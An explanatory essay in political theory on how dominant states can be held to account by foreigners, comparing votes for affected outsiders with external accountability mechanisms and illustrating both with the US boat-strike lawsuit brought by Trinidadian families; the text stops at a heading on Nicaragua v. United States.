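# Votes for outsiders or external accountability: how powerful states can be made to answer to foreigners

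## What it means to hold a powerful state to account

Powerful states often make decisions that harm foreigners. A rich country's farm subsidies can undercut growers on another continent, and its armed forces can kill people whose own country is not at war with it. The people affected are outsiders, meaning that they are not citizens of the state and do not live under its government, and they have no vote there. Proposals to protect them are of two kinds. One would give outsiders a say in the decisions. The other would make the state answer for its actions, whether to courts, other governments, public critics, funders, investors or third parties acting for the people harmed. Scholars of international relations call this answerability external accountability.

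A recent case is the United States' campaign of strikes on small boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, which began on 2 September 2025. On 14 October an American missile killed all six people aboard a boat travelling from Venezuela to Trinidad. The dead included two Trinidadians, Chad Joseph, 26, and Rishi Samaroo, 41, according to *Burnley v. United States*, a page by the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents their relatives. Joseph's mother and Samaroo's sister sued in a federal court in Massachusetts in January 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Burnley v. United States* summarises both sides' positions. The families allege the two men had been fishing off the Venezuelan coast and were on their way home. The government defends its strikes as part of an armed conflict with drug cartels. The families reply that no such conflict exists and that, even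 if it did, the strikes would be war crimes. By June 2026 US Southern Command, the military headquarters for the region, had reported at least 200 deaths in 62 strikes, according to The Center Square's *U.S. seeks dismissal of lawsuit over deadly boat strikes*.

The relatives of Joseph and Samaroo, the government of Trinidad and Tobago, an American or international court, and the American electorate might each claim the right to call the United States to account for the two deaths. They would not all ask the same questions, and some could not act on the answers. Sorting their claims requires a definition of accountability.

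### The parts of an accountability relationship

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) defines accountability as one party's recognised right to judge another's conduct against a standard and to punish it for falling short. This requires four things: a standard that both sides accept, information about what the power-holder did, a sanction, and general agreement that this judge has the authority to act as one. Information and sanctions are not enough without the other two.

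The boat strikes have some of each. The two sides agree on standards more than it might seem. By arguing that it is in an armed conflict, the US government accepts that the killings need a legal justification. The two sides disagree about which body of law applies and whether the facts fit it.

Information is scarcer, because the government has kept secret the memorandum that sets out its legal reasoning. In September 2026 a federal judge rejected most of its grounds for secrecy and ordered it to let him read the memorandum in private, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* and Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo on 'Cold-Blooded Murder'* (2026). (The Center is a party to the dispute and welcomed the ruling as a victory for accountability.) The order does not yet let the families, or anyone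 else who might want to judge the policy, see the memorandum.

Sanctions are even rarer. The families want damages, but in its memorandum of 5 June 2026 the United States (2026) asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that neither Massachusetts nor any other federal district was a proper place to bring the case, that the relatives lacked standing, and that the court should not create a new claim for them under the Alien Tort Statute, a law that lets foreigners bring certain suits in American courts. The Center Square noted that the motion did not address whether the killings were lawful. The judge terminated the motion in July, after the families had amended their complaint, and then stayed the case until proceedings over the two men's estates in Trinidad and Tobago are complete. As of late October 2026, the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse showed no relief.

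The fourth element, the recognised right to judge, separates the 2005 definition from one that Keohane had given two years earlier. In *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*, Keohane (2003) counted a relationship as one of accountability if someone claimed a right to influence a power-holder and in fact had that influence. On that test, he said, almost every organised body is accountable to some extent, because almost all of them sometimes give way to people who make moral claims on them. Grant and Keohane also require that others generally recognise the claim. This stricter definition fits the case of powerful states better, since they tend to dispute whether outsiders have the standing to judge them. Accountability, then, is a relationship in which one party may judge another's conduct by accepted standards, demand information about it and penalise failure.

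Accountability comes in degrees. Keohane pointed out in the 2003 article that the judging party may not know what to ask, may not get everything it asks for, and may hurt itself by imposing a sanction, which is one reason sanctions are rarer than complaints. At its weakest, accountability exists only on paper. Stalin was formally an agent of the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet legislature, but a member who demanded an explanation from him would soon have been killed.

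### Limits on power that are not accountability

Many things restrain governments without holding them to account. Grant and Keohane distinguish three, and the distinction is useful because a state may escape one and still be restrained by another.

Checks and balances stop a decision from taking effect until another body, with interests of its own, agrees to it. The American president's veto over legislation is a check, while impeachment is an accountability mechanism because it comes after the conduct in question. The boat campaign went ahead without a check from Congress, which never authorised the strikes, according to ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), the families' revised pleading. Later in 2026 Representative Thomas Massie brought eight articles of impeachment against the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, one of them over unauthorised attacks on boats that had killed at least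 243 people. The effort failed to advance in the House after several Democrats did not turn up in time to vote, according to Truthout's *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue US Over Boat Strike, Alleged Subsequent Torture*. The line between before and after is not perfectly sharp in practice, because an official who expects to be held to account may hold back in advance. But that restraint depends on the later sanction, and it disappears if nobody believes the sanction will come.

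Coercion is the oldest limit on states. In the classical European balance of power, states used force, or the threat of it, to restrain a neighbour that might overwhelm the rest. If a state broke a treaty, the injured party could rely only on its own strength or its allies'. No one in that system had an accepted right to judge, and a coalition could attack a state that had broken no rule as readily as one that had. Politicians who launch a war to "hold someone accountable" are therefore using the phrase loosely. In *Accountability in World Politics*, Keohane (2006) grants that coercion is sometimes the only option. Al-Qaeda shares no values, or even a common moral vocabulary, with its potential victims, so the victims can stop it but cannot call it to account. He prefers accountability where it is feasible because it restrains power regularly and without the enormous losses that using force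 brings.

A state faces a negotiation constraint when it needs others' agreement to get what it wants, whether or not it has broken any standard. Nineteenth-century governments that bargained over tariffs in pairs often had to settle for less than they wanted because the other side would not otherwise sign, not because anyone was judging them.

Real cases tend to be mixed. Grant and Keohane's fullest example is the fight over farm subsidies in the Doha Round, the trade talks that began in 2001 under the World Trade Organization (WTO). Rich countries' subsidies were then about seven times as large as all official development aid, and they severely harmed very poor countries. Governments of poor countries refused to make trade agreements without concessions on subsidies, which is a negotiation constraint. They also embarrassed the rich countries, which had spent years denouncing one another's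 agricultural protection and now struggled to defend their own. That is accountability, through criticism by peers and damage to reputation. When Grant and Keohane wrote, the WTO was moving "haltingly" towards limits on subsidies, and it is hard to separate the effects of the two pressures. If the rich countries stopped wanting a deal, the poor countries would lose their bargaining power, but the embarrassment would remain.

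### Internal and external accountability

People who call an institution "unaccountable" often mean that it answers to the wrong people. Keohane's example in the 2006 article is the World Bank, which answers to the governments that created and fund it, with rich governments holding the most votes. Its decisions also change the lives of poor farmers in developing countries, who have no comparable power over it. The Bank therefore has a good deal of internal accountability (answerability to those who authorised or fund the power-holder) but much less external accountability (answerability to people whom the power-holder affects but who did not authorise it).

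Accountability to those who granted power can conflict with accountability to those affected by it. Grant and Keohane mention that senior World Bank officials who badly antagonised the US government, such as the former chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, had to resign. If the Bank should answer to those who gave it power, that is how things should work. A farmer who agreed with Stiglitz would see it differently. In a single democratic world state the conflict would disappear, since shareholders and farmers would vote in the same elections. Keohane thinks this is unrealistic because states with money will not hand it over without substantial control of its use. Anyone who argues that everyone affected should have a vote has to address that difficulty.

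The same split exists in states. A government can report fully to its own citizens, lose office when it displeases them, and still treat foreigners badly, and it may do so *because* it answers to its citizens. Farmers who receive subsidies vote in the country's elections, while the foreign growers who lose their market do not. A politician who abolished the subsidies for the foreigners' sake would lose votes at home and gain none abroad. Grant and Keohane make a similar point about companies, whose shareholders have little reason to object when the firm profits at outsiders' expense. They also warn that relying on domestic democracy to police world politics could widen the gap between rich and poor countries, because rich countries are generally more democratic.

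Strong support at home can also make criticism from abroad less effective. In the months before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, France, Germany and Russia tried to deny the United States legitimacy, but they did not stop the war. Grant and Keohane attribute the American government's immunity to this pressure partly to its military strength and partly to a public that did not mind foreigners criticising its leaders.

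Domestic democracy can still be useful to outsiders. Keohane observed that the American public reacted in a "remarkably muted" way to abuses at the Abu Ghraib prison and the Guantanamo Bay detention camp, while a stronger reaction abroad kept attention on both and eventually gave them more weight within the United States. Foreign criticism gives arguments and moral support to a domestic minority that already opposes the policy, and it worries other citizens who care about their country's standing. Massie's impeachment articles are an example of a domestic institution taking up harm to foreigners. But an American legislator introduced them, and the decision belonged to American legislators. The families in Trinidad could neither start that process nor appeal against its result.

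### Seven mechanisms, and which of them can reach a state

Grant and Keohane identify seven accountability mechanisms that operate in world politics. Keohane's 2003 article listed eight, including elections, which he and Grant later dropped as irrelevant to today's global institutions.

| Mechanism | Who judges | Who answers | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation | Their subordinates | Lost career opportunities |
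| Supervisory | States | A multilateral organisation and its head | Less freedom to act, loss of office |
| Fiscal | Funders | The body they fund | A smaller budget |
| Legal | Courts | An official or agency | Anything from narrower authority to criminal penalties |
| Market | Shareholders, bondholders and consumers | A firm or government | Costlier capital, or none |
| Peer | Similar organisations | An organisation and its leaders | Weaker ties and less support from others |
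| Public reputational | Peers and the wider public | An individual or agency | Lost reputation, prestige and self-esteem |

Hierarchical accountability applies to officials within a state but not to the state as a whole, which has no superior. Supervisory and fiscal accountability do apply to states, but mainly to weak ones. A poor government that relies on aid to balance its budget may accept supervision by the World Bank or the International Monetary Fund in return for support, though it often manages to evade the terms. Independent states of middling power vary greatly in how accountable they are. Members of the European Union try hard not to diverge from one another, whereas a self-financing autocracy such as North Korea is very difficult for anyone to hold to account.

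Great powers are at the far end of this range. They don't depend on grants, and they often resist international courts, though Grant and Keohane treat the WTO, whose rulings bind its members, as the main exception. They also say that large states do not depend on markets. That seems too strong, because Keohane himself wrote a year later that financial markets can constrain democratic governments by raising the cost of their debt, and he did not exempt large ones. Still, bondholders worry about repayment, so the deaths of two Trinidadians would be unlikely to affect the price of American debt.

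Peer and reputational accountability are the only external forms to which Grant and Keohane find very powerful democracies consistently subject. Both depend on broad agreement about what counts as legitimate conduct, which was missing over Iraq. Keohane calls extremely powerful states "virtually immune" if they refuse to be held to account, but says that even the United States has to worry about its reputation. As evidence he cites its efforts to repair the damage after the invasion, when it accepted that the International Criminal Court might have jurisdiction over crimes in Sudan and cooperated more with others over North Korea and Iran. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because the United States wanted other governments' help with North Korea and Iran, and a negotiation constraint would explain its cooperation there at least as well as concern for its reputation.

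Grant and Keohane rate negotiation constraints above all the accountability mechanisms for relatively powerful states. However, the more powerful the state, the less such constraints may bind it on any single issue. They also argue that anyone who wants to hold the powerful to account needs power too, but leave open whether it must be equal power. The United States needs very little from others to carry out the boat strikes. According to the families' complaint, a White House official has said that the military conducts most of them with drones launched from American naval vessels. The boats are in international waters, so neighbouring governments can't obstruct these strikes by refusing the use of their runways. The campaign has continued despite more than a year of legal criticism. Ceder (2026), in *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*, reported that Southern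 Command struck another vessel on 30 November 2026, killing six people.

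## Giving affected outsiders a vote

The families of Chad Joseph and Rishi Samaroo want a court to judge the boat strikes after the event. Another remedy would have given Trinidadians a say in choosing the government that ordered the strikes. The argument for it relies on a view of legitimate power that Grant and Keohane call the participation model, in which the people entitled to hold the powerful to account are those affected by their decisions.

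The model starts from the premise that nobody else both knows your interests and cares about them as much as you do, so ideally you would make your own decisions. It also assumes that people count equally, so when a decision has to be collective, the closest thing to deciding for yourself is an equal share in deciding with others. It follows that power is legitimate only so far as its results reflect what people want, and that whoever holds it must answer to everyone it affects. This argument doesn't depend on citizenship, so an affected fisherman in Trinidad seems to have as good a claim as a voter in Ohio.

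The model has two variants. In direct democracy, the people give instructions and officials carry them out. Since whole populations cannot meet, the next best thing is large assemblies of representatives who resemble their constituents, with frequent elections, term limits and referendums. In the populist variant, the people entrust a leader or party to speak for them against special interests, then judge the results and grant more power if they approve. Direct democracy would let outsiders shape a policy in advance, while the populist variant would let them judge it afterward. The populist variant also needs a leader who can credibly speak for everyone affected. A president who claims to speak for the people nearly always means the people of one nation, and can easily treat foreign farmers as another special interest.

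### Does being affected earn a vote?

The Oxford political theorist David Miller doubts that it usually does. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (2020), he gives the example of job applicants. The decision may matter enormously to them, and they know their own interests better than the selection committee does, but nobody thinks they should sit on the committee. Likewise, the employees of firms bidding for a government contract should not help to award it. These people can demand due consideration, meaning that the decision-makers weigh their interests fairly. The first premise is therefore a good reason to listen to people, but sometimes also a reason not to let them decide, because each cares most about their own case.

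The examples are persuasive partly because applicants have other protection. Employment law limits what the committee may do, and the employer usually wants the best candidate. Foreigners harmed by a powerful state often have no equivalent. Miller says there are generally ways other than political participation to make sure that decision-makers properly consider people's interests. The dispute is over whether the relatives in Trinidad have any such way.

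He also questions whether a vote would help. If the newly included people are a minority, they may lose every time, and the old majority may harden its position when they challenge it. One answer is that people have a right to take part in decisions that affect them, even if they lose. Miller thinks that having an interest at stake is not enough to create such a right.

Some choices seem to belong to one person no matter how many others they affect. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, a chapter in a 2024 collection, gives marriage, religion and occupation as examples. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who all want to marry the same woman. Her decision affects all of them, but only she is entitled to make it. Robert Goodin, the best-known defender of votes for everyone affected, replies in his chapter of *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*,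 edited by Bowman (2022), that if all five have a vote, each man will vote for himself, so the man she votes for will win with two votes to one for each of the others. This works only if the men don't cooperate, since any three who agreed on a husband could outvote her.

States claim a right to decide some matters without outside interference. This claim is reasonable for, say, the language used in schools, but much weaker for killing people in international waters. Even the chapter on self-determination treats such rights as subject to duties of justice.

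The equality premise raises a different problem. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that if people earn a say by having interests at stake, it is unclear why those with far more at stake should get only an equal vote. Goodin answers that stakes even out when one body decides many things. You care more about schools, your neighbour cares more about roads, and over a full term one vote each is about right. He concedes that this answer fails for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board. It also seems to fail for foreigners voting in American elections, because an American has a stake in nearly everything the federal government does, whereas a Trinidadian's stake is concentrated in its use of force, its trade policy and a few other matters. On those matters, however, a Trinidadian may have more at stake than almost any American, as Joseph's mother did in the boat strikes.

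### Where the public ends

Even if being affected earns people a vote, someone has to draw up the list of voters. Grant and Keohane point out that anyone who buys petrol would be entitled to take part in the deliberations of OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. Anyone affected by world interest rates, including borrowers in most countries, could claim a place in discussions at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.

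In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl called the principle that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it "very likely the best general principle of inclusion" available, but wondered whether he had opened Pandora's box. A Latin American friend had told him, half in jest, that his people should vote in American elections because the results had profound consequences for his country. Dahl did not dismiss the remark as absurd, but it plainly troubled him. Fung and Gray (2024) suggest in *The All-Affected Principle* that extending participation beyond a country's borders, which Dahl saw as a defect of the principle, may be an advantage when pollution, trade and migration also cross them.

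Goodin's 2007 article *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* argues, in Fung and Gray's summary, that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. Nobody can tell whom a decision will affect until it has been made, and by then it is too late to draw up the electoral roll. Including everyone the decision could affect solves that problem but soon extends the vote to more or less the whole world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading of the principle, but that it defeats the principle's original purpose, which was to settle where a democracy's boundaries lie.

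In the 2022 chapter, Goodin explains why national electorates once made sense. People dealt with their neighbours most often, most deeply, over the widest range of matters and with the greatest certainty. In seventeenth-century Graubünden, a self-governing republic enclosed by the Alps, hardly anyone outside felt the effects of its laws. Distance was a good proxy for those four features of people's dealings, but he thinks it has become a poor one.

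Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist at McGill University, bases his argument on coercion instead of effects. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) he asked to whom a state must justify its border controls, and in *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (2010) he argued that laws coerce people by threatening punishment and authorising officials to use force. On his account, coercion invades people's autonomy, so those subject to a law have a right to take part in making it. Border laws apply to foreigners, so they too must have a part in making them.

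Miller replied that a law which only forbids something, and leaves people plenty of other good options, does not coerce them in the sense that matters. If Jane says she won't join Peter at a particular Thai restaurant, Peter's autonomy is intact. Abizadeh changed the example so that Jane credibly threatens to kill Peter if he eats there. Peter can still eat anywhere else, but she is obviously coercing him. Miller's distinction would also exempt the law against murder from any need for democratic justification, because that law too only forbids something. Abizadeh has the better argument about what counts as coercion, but he still needs to show that coerced people are owed a vote rather than fair treatment. In *The Democratic Case for Open Borders*, Wellman examines whether that further step is plausible.

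Abizadeh was writing about borders, but his argument also applies to the boat strikes. He holds that a secret directive to use force subjects people to coercion just as much as a published law, because armed officials stand ready to act either way. On that view, the crews of small boats in the southern Caribbean live under American coercion even though the memorandum justifying the strikes is secret. They would have a claim to take part in making the policy on strikes but not to vote on American schools, which makes this principle more manageable than Goodin's.

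Even if only people subject to a law can vote on it, the electorate can still grow very large. Many states have laws against terrorism, drug trafficking or counterfeiting their currency that apply to anyone anywhere, and Goodin argues that everyone subject to such a law would be entitled to a vote on it. Miller answers that few foreigners have heard of these laws, which do not shape their lives as their own government's laws do. Where states do overreach, he thinks they should stop and rely on agreements with other states to deal with cross-border crime. That is sensible, but it depends on states being willing to stop.

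Miller, developing a 2009 article, *Democracy's Domain*, argues that we should ask what makes a democracy work. Members need roughly equal influence, which they get by deciding many things together over time, so that those who lose on one question win on another. They also need enough solidarity to obey laws they dislike and to avoid imposing laws that others could not accept. Existing states often meet these conditions, but a new electorate assembled for each decision would not. This is a strong argument about what makes a group of voters work well, but it offers little to the people such a group harms. Voters who treat each other fairly and share a sense of solidarity can still be content with farm subsidies that ruin growers abroad.

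Grant and Keohane object that the world has no public. It has no legal public, because no institution defines a body of people with authority to act for the whole world, and no sociological one, because only a small minority identify and communicate with others on a global scale, or even follow world events closely. They cite surveys from the 1990s, covering 70 countries, in which 15% of respondents identified primarily with their continent or the world, 38% with their nation and 47% with their locality or region.

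The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because more people put their locality first than their nation, yet nobody concludes that nations have no publics. Voting together may also create a sense of common membership. Miller reports that theorists disagree about whether cooperation can create solidarity or requires a shared identity first. The lack of a legal public is the stronger part of the objection. A country can work out who its voters are because it already knows who lives under its laws, but nobody has a list of the people affected by the Federal Reserve's decisions, and no institution has the authority to draw one up.

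According to Grant and Keohane, Dahl's 1999 essay *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* presents a choice between giving up the benefits of international cooperation for the sake of democracy and accepting rule by undemocratic, unaccountable organisations. They reply that the choice arises only if elections are the sole means of accountability.

### Foreign votes in an American election

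About 155 million people voted in the 2024 US presidential election, and Donald Trump received about 2.3 million more votes than Kamala Harris. The world has roughly 5.7 billion adults, about 5.4 billion of them outside the United States. Suppose every adult in the world had an equal vote, turnout matched the American rate of just under 60%, and the candidate with the most votes won, with no Electoral College.

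Foreigners would cast about 3.2 billion ballots, and Americans less than 5% of the total. A lead for Harris of 0.1 percentage points among foreigners would have reversed the result. If every American voter had backed the same candidate, foreigners could still have elected the other by splitting 53 to 47. Foreign voters would outnumber American voters even if only 3% of eligible foreigners voted. Giving each foreign ballot a twentieth of the weight of an American one would give the two groups about equal total weight.

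Foreigners would not vote as a bloc, because Indonesians, Nigerians and Germans want different things from Washington. But they would all have an interest in a larger share of the American budget, which American taxpayers fund. And the people with the most at stake could still lose. Trinidad and Tobago has about a million adults, or roughly one in 5,000 of the enlarged electorate, while India and China together have more than a third. A candidate would have little reason to spend time on the deaths of two Trinidadians. Miller's warning that inclusion may not change the outcome applies fully to Trinidadian voters.

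An election binds a state only if the losers accept it. Here the people who would have to hand over power, pay the taxes and obey the orders would nearly all be Americans, whose votes would have just fallen to about a twentieth of their former weight. They would also have had to agree to the change, because it would require a constitutional amendment, which three-quarters of the states must ratify. Goodin himself gives a historical reason to expect them to refuse. Before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, the radical newspaper *Poor Man's Guardian* trusted that the middle-class men about to gain the vote would help workers win it too. Once the middle-class men had the vote, they preferred to keep the institutions they used to attack. Other countries could perhaps force a weak state to admit foreign voters, but then they could also restrain it by other means.

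Goodin's preferred scheme is more modest than a world vote for the American president. He would add a tier of government above states, with power only over matters that cross borders, and give everyone affected one vote for its representatives. American voters would keep control of their schools and zoning, but they would cast about one in twenty of the votes for the representatives who decide on war and trade, where a dominant state has most to lose by giving way. Goodin doesn't expect early success. In *Global democracy* (2010), he notes that within states a wide franchise came late, after rulers' power had been limited and they had been made accountable.

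### Influence before the decision

These objections do not remove the main advantage of giving outsiders a vote, which is that they could influence a decision before it is carried out. Accountability comes after the act and cannot undo it, so any damages won in Massachusetts would not bring back Joseph or Samaroo.

A vote acts earlier than external accountability because it helps choose who will decide. Candidates who need the vote must consider the voter's interests before they have any power to harm them. But a vote gives only loose control over particular decisions. The boat strikes began ten months after the 2024 election, and nobody had voted on them. Only the direct variant of the participation model, which includes instructions and referendums, would have let people vote on the strikes themselves.

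Outsiders can also have weaker kinds of influence before a decision is made, without getting a vote. Fung and Gray mention a right to speak in public deliberations and a duty on decision-makers to review the effects on people outside. Grant and Keohane suggest procedures like those that require an agency to publish a draft rule and take comments before adopting it. A government might accept these far more readily than it would accept foreign voters, because officials can read every comment from Trinidad and go ahead anyway, but they can't ignore votes that decide whether they hold office.

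## Answering to those who granted the power

An American official who reads the comments from Trinidad and ignores them can argue that Americans elected the government and pay for it, so it answers to Americans. Grant and Keohane call the theory behind this argument the delegation model.

On this model, power is legitimate only if the people it came from agreed to hand it over, and only while it serves the purposes they intended. For a country, those purposes are the protection of rights and the public good. Officials get their authority from holding an office with defined duties, not from wealth, birth or superior force. They abuse it when they exceed the powers of the office or use them for another purpose. They answer to whoever entrusted them with the power, which may be a whole people or a smaller body.

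Supporters of the participation model accept elected representatives only because whole populations can't meet. Supporters of the delegation model think representation is better than direct democracy, because voters know whom to blame for a decision and can judge it without having made it themselves.

### Agents and trustees

The delegation model has two variants, which differ in how much freedom the official has. The principal–agent variant comes from economists' models of employment. The agent should do what the principal (the employer, or the voters) would do in the agent's place. Any departure from the principal's wishes counts as a failure, and the remedy is to give the agent better incentives.

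Grant and Keohane think this fits politics badly. Unlike employees, officials make rules that the people who gave them power must obey. Voters also choose many officials for their judgement and expect them to use it. A judge sometimes has a duty to refuse what the people who appointed her want.

Under the trustee variant, an office-holder can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within the powers and served the purposes of the office.

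Suppose most American voters wanted the boat strikes, but the officer in charge believed the strikes were illegal. As a pure agent he should order them, but as a trustee he should refuse, because obeying the law is one of the duties of his office. The trustee variant therefore gives foreigners some protection when the law that binds the official also covers them. But the official owes that duty to Americans, and only Americans and their institutions can enforce it.

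Grant and Keohane compare these two variants with the two variants of the participation model in a two-by-two table. The entries describe what would count as failure in each case.

| | Those affected may judge (participation) | Those who granted the power may judge (delegation) |
|---|---|---|
| **Power-holder follows instructions** | Direct democracy: officials depart from what the people affected told them to do | Principal–agent: officials depart from the wishes of those who empowered them |
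| **Power-holder uses discretion** | Populist: the people affected disapprove of the results | Trustee: officials neglect or exceed the duties of their office |

In the top row, control begins before officials act, and accountability is needed only if they disobey. In the bottom row, nobody tells officials what to decide, so control depends almost entirely on checks or on judgement afterwards.

Within a democracy, people rarely have to choose among the four, because the voters who granted the power also live under it and an election satisfies all four at once. The choice matters when the people who granted the power are not the ones who live under it.

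### The Treasury and the poor

The World Bank gets its power from different people than those its decisions affect. Under the delegation model, the Bank should answer to the governments that fund it, and above all to the US Treasury Secretary. Yet in 2000 it called for the "empowerment" of poor people, to make public bodies more accountable and responsive to them. Grant and Keohane point out that this reasoning could easily extend to the Bank and give poor people more power inside it.

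Suppose the Bank lends a government money for a dam. The government repays on time and the Bank's board is satisfied, but several thousand villagers lose their land with little compensation. The Bank has done well under the delegation model, at least in its principal–agent form, but it has failed under the participation model, however satisfied its board is.

The Bank's founding articles charged it with post-war reconstruction and with promoting investment and trade, and mentioned less developed countries only in a subordinate clause. By 2003 its website described poverty reduction as its overarching goal. If that is now its purpose, then under the trustee variant, officials who please the Treasury while making villagers poorer are bad trustees. But the villagers still have no authority to make that judgment, which remains with the governments.

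Arguments about the Bank often go unresolved for this reason, and both sides can be right. Its officials say they answer to their supervisors and to member states, while the non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that attack them answer to nobody. The NGOs say the Bank is unaccountable because it ignores the people its projects affect.

The NGOs' victories do not always help the poor either. Grant and Keohane thought that, after years of criticism over big dams, the Bank would be very reluctant to build any more, including ones that would do good. Villagers who would have gained electricity had no more say in that outcome than those who would have lost their land. Later research treats such conflicts as normal. *The scope of accountability of international organisations* offers a theory of how power, institutional design and public attention affect which kinds of accountability an organisation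 can deliver, and what contradictions result.

### Judgement by a client or by a tribunal

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Accountability* (2014), distinguishes agent accountability from forensic accountability. Agent accountability is what an estate agent owes a client. He acts in her name, so she may demand an account of what he has done and dismiss him if she doesn't like it. Forensic accountability is what a tyrant faces when a tribunal, which need not be a formal court, impartially assesses his actions under a norm that already exists.

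The client decides for herself what to judge her agent on. She can dismiss him for his taste in houses, though a court could not convict him for that. Waldron says a defendant really answers only to the law.

The duty to inform also differs. An agent must explain to his client what he has been doing, in terms she can understand, and not leave her to find out for herself. Waldron concludes that when citizens cannot learn what their rulers are doing, the rulers have failed in a duty. By that standard, the US government owes Americans an intelligible explanation of the legal basis for the boat strikes, and nobody should have had to go to court over the memorandum. It does not owe Joseph's mother an explanation on the same ground, because it was not acting in her name.

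Waldron thinks an agent owes an account even when his conduct is impeccable and nobody is thinking of punishing him. Grant and Keohane make sanctions part of the definition of accountability. Their stricter test seems right for outsiders facing a dominant state, since such a state could publish explanations for years without changing what it does.

Waldron also prefers the agency model of democracy to a trust, because the beneficiary of a trust is mostly passive. A settlor sets up the trust and a trustee runs it, and the beneficiary can call the trustee to account only in limited circumstances and on terms the settlor laid down. The trust model does, however, describe the World Bank's relationship with the poor rather well.

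Outsiders have more to gain from forensic accountability, because a tribunal can hold people to account even if they were never anyone's agents. The relatives of Joseph and Samaroo need a norm against killing civilians and a tribunal willing to apply it, but they do not need to show that the United States was working for them.

### Power that no foreigner granted

A state acting on people abroad is neither their agent nor their trustee. Grant and Keohane observe that no group even remotely representative of the world's population ever authorised any state to act. The same is true of multinational companies and NGOs. Among the main power-holders in world politics, only international organisations received their authority explicitly from others, namely states. Anyone who thinks accountability matters only where someone has delegated power will therefore overlook the most powerful actors.

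The American official might reply that Americans did authorise their government to use force abroad. John Locke, whom Grant and Keohane cite for the delegation model, held that nobody can give another person more power than he has himself. If the men on the boats had been attacking the United States, Americans would have had a right to defend themselves and could have passed it on to their government. If Joseph and Samaroo were on their way home from fishing, no American had a right to kill them, so Americans could not have given their government that right by electing it. The delegation model can therefore explain why the killings would be an abuse of power, but it does not give anyone in Trinidad the right to judge them.

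The participation model gives everyone affected by a state's actions, including foreigners, the right to judge it. But it relies on votes and direct participation, and a dominant state won't give foreigners a vote. External accountability keeps the right to judge without requiring a vote: the people affected, or others acting for them, judge the state after the event against a standard, much as a tribunal would.

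Outsiders never granted the power, so they set no terms for judging its use. Grant and Keohane find substitute standards in international law and in informal norms about human rights, democracy and extreme inequality. In the late 1990s activists attacked Nike over the pay and conditions of workers making its shoes in countries such as Vietnam. Nike had not necessarily broken any law, and the workers had never granted it any power, but the criticism made sense to people who bought the shoes.

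The human rights norms Grant and Keohane have in mind are those widely shared by the elites and publics of the most powerful states. A dominant state will find it awkward to reject standards it helped to spread, but those standards may never cover harms that powerful countries do not regard as wrongs.

### Doing without the ballot

Ferejohn (2007), in *Accountability in a Global Context*, gives some reason to think this is a poor substitute for a vote. He separates political accountability, in which voters can dismiss a government without giving any reason, from legal accountability, which requires public reasons based on general rules. He argues that global institutions must rely on the legal kind even where the political kind would be more attractive.

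Foreigners who can take a state to a tribunal but cannot vote in its elections have much less power over it than its voters do. Many farm subsidies may be lawful, in which case a tribunal can do nothing for the foreign growers they ruin. Voters can punish a lawful policy for being cruel or stupid. They also choose who governs next, while a successful plaintiff gets a remedy for only one wrong.

For people in the two families' position, though, a court may be more useful than a vote. A court that hears a case has to deal with the plaintiffs, however few they are, whereas two families would hardly count in a world election. Legal accountability suits small groups who have suffered a clear wrong, but it does little for large numbers of people when a lawful policy slowly makes them poorer.

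The political theorist Michael Goodhart argues in *Democratic Accountability in Global Politics* (2011) that accountability is democratic because of the standards it enforces, and that who enforces them is secondary. He had earlier argued in *Human Rights and Global Democracy* (2008) that protecting everyone's human rights could be a way to realise democracy's commitment to freedom and equality, even without direct popular control. On this view, an American judge who upheld the fishermen's right to life would be serving democracy, even though no Trinidadian had chosen her.

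This means a state can be held to account without first finding a global public. But someone still has to interpret the standards. In the boat strikes, whoever decides whether the law of armed conflict applies largely settles the case. If the US government decides that alone, its acceptance that the killings need a legal justification helps the families very little. Goodhart is right that the judge need not be one of the victims or elected by them, but the judge must be independent of the state being judged.

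Goodin is more hopeful that the vote will come eventually, since within states it came last, after rulers had accepted limits and begun to answer to a few people. In England, for example, Magna Carta empowered twenty-five barons in 1215 to seize the king's castles if he broke his promises, but women did not get the vote on the same terms as men until 1928. If world politics is at the stage England had reached in 1215, the fact that powerful states answer only to a few others is no reason for despair.

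Accountability to a few does not always widen. Venice's doge answered to a council of nobles, which largely closed its membership to new families in 1297, and the republic was still an oligarchy when Napoleon ended it in 1797. Where the franchise did widen, the people excluded had ways to press for the vote. British workers lived under the government they wanted to influence, and they could strike, riot or refuse to fight for it. Fishermen in Trinidad can do none of this to the United States. Accountability to a few probably does tend to widen to include people who can make trouble for those in power, but a dominant state has less to fear from outsiders than kings had from their own subjects.

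### What reaches a great power

Grant and Keohane argue that very powerful democracies are consistently subject only to judgement by their peers and damage to their reputation. Both are on the participation side of the table, since critics of a state need not have granted it power. But the people who take part are rarely the people most affected. For example, France, Germany and Russia challenged the legitimacy of the invasion of Iraq, but Iraqis were the ones who would live through it.

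The word "consistently" allows for a court or an investor occasionally restraining a great power. A state can also be criticised without changing course, as the Iraq war showed. The claim would be too pessimistic if great powers regularly obeyed judgements against them on matters they cared about, or dropped policies because lenders objected. It would be too optimistic if condemnation by allies and the public rarely changed what they did.

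## International courts: Nicaragua v. United States

Nicaragua v. United States was a clear test of whether a great power will obey a court on a matter it cares about. In April 1984 Nicaragua, a country of about three million people, sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over the American role in a war against the Nicaraguan government. Nicaragua won on most points two years later, but the United States rejected the ruling and never paid the compensation the Court said it owed.

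### How a state comes before the Court

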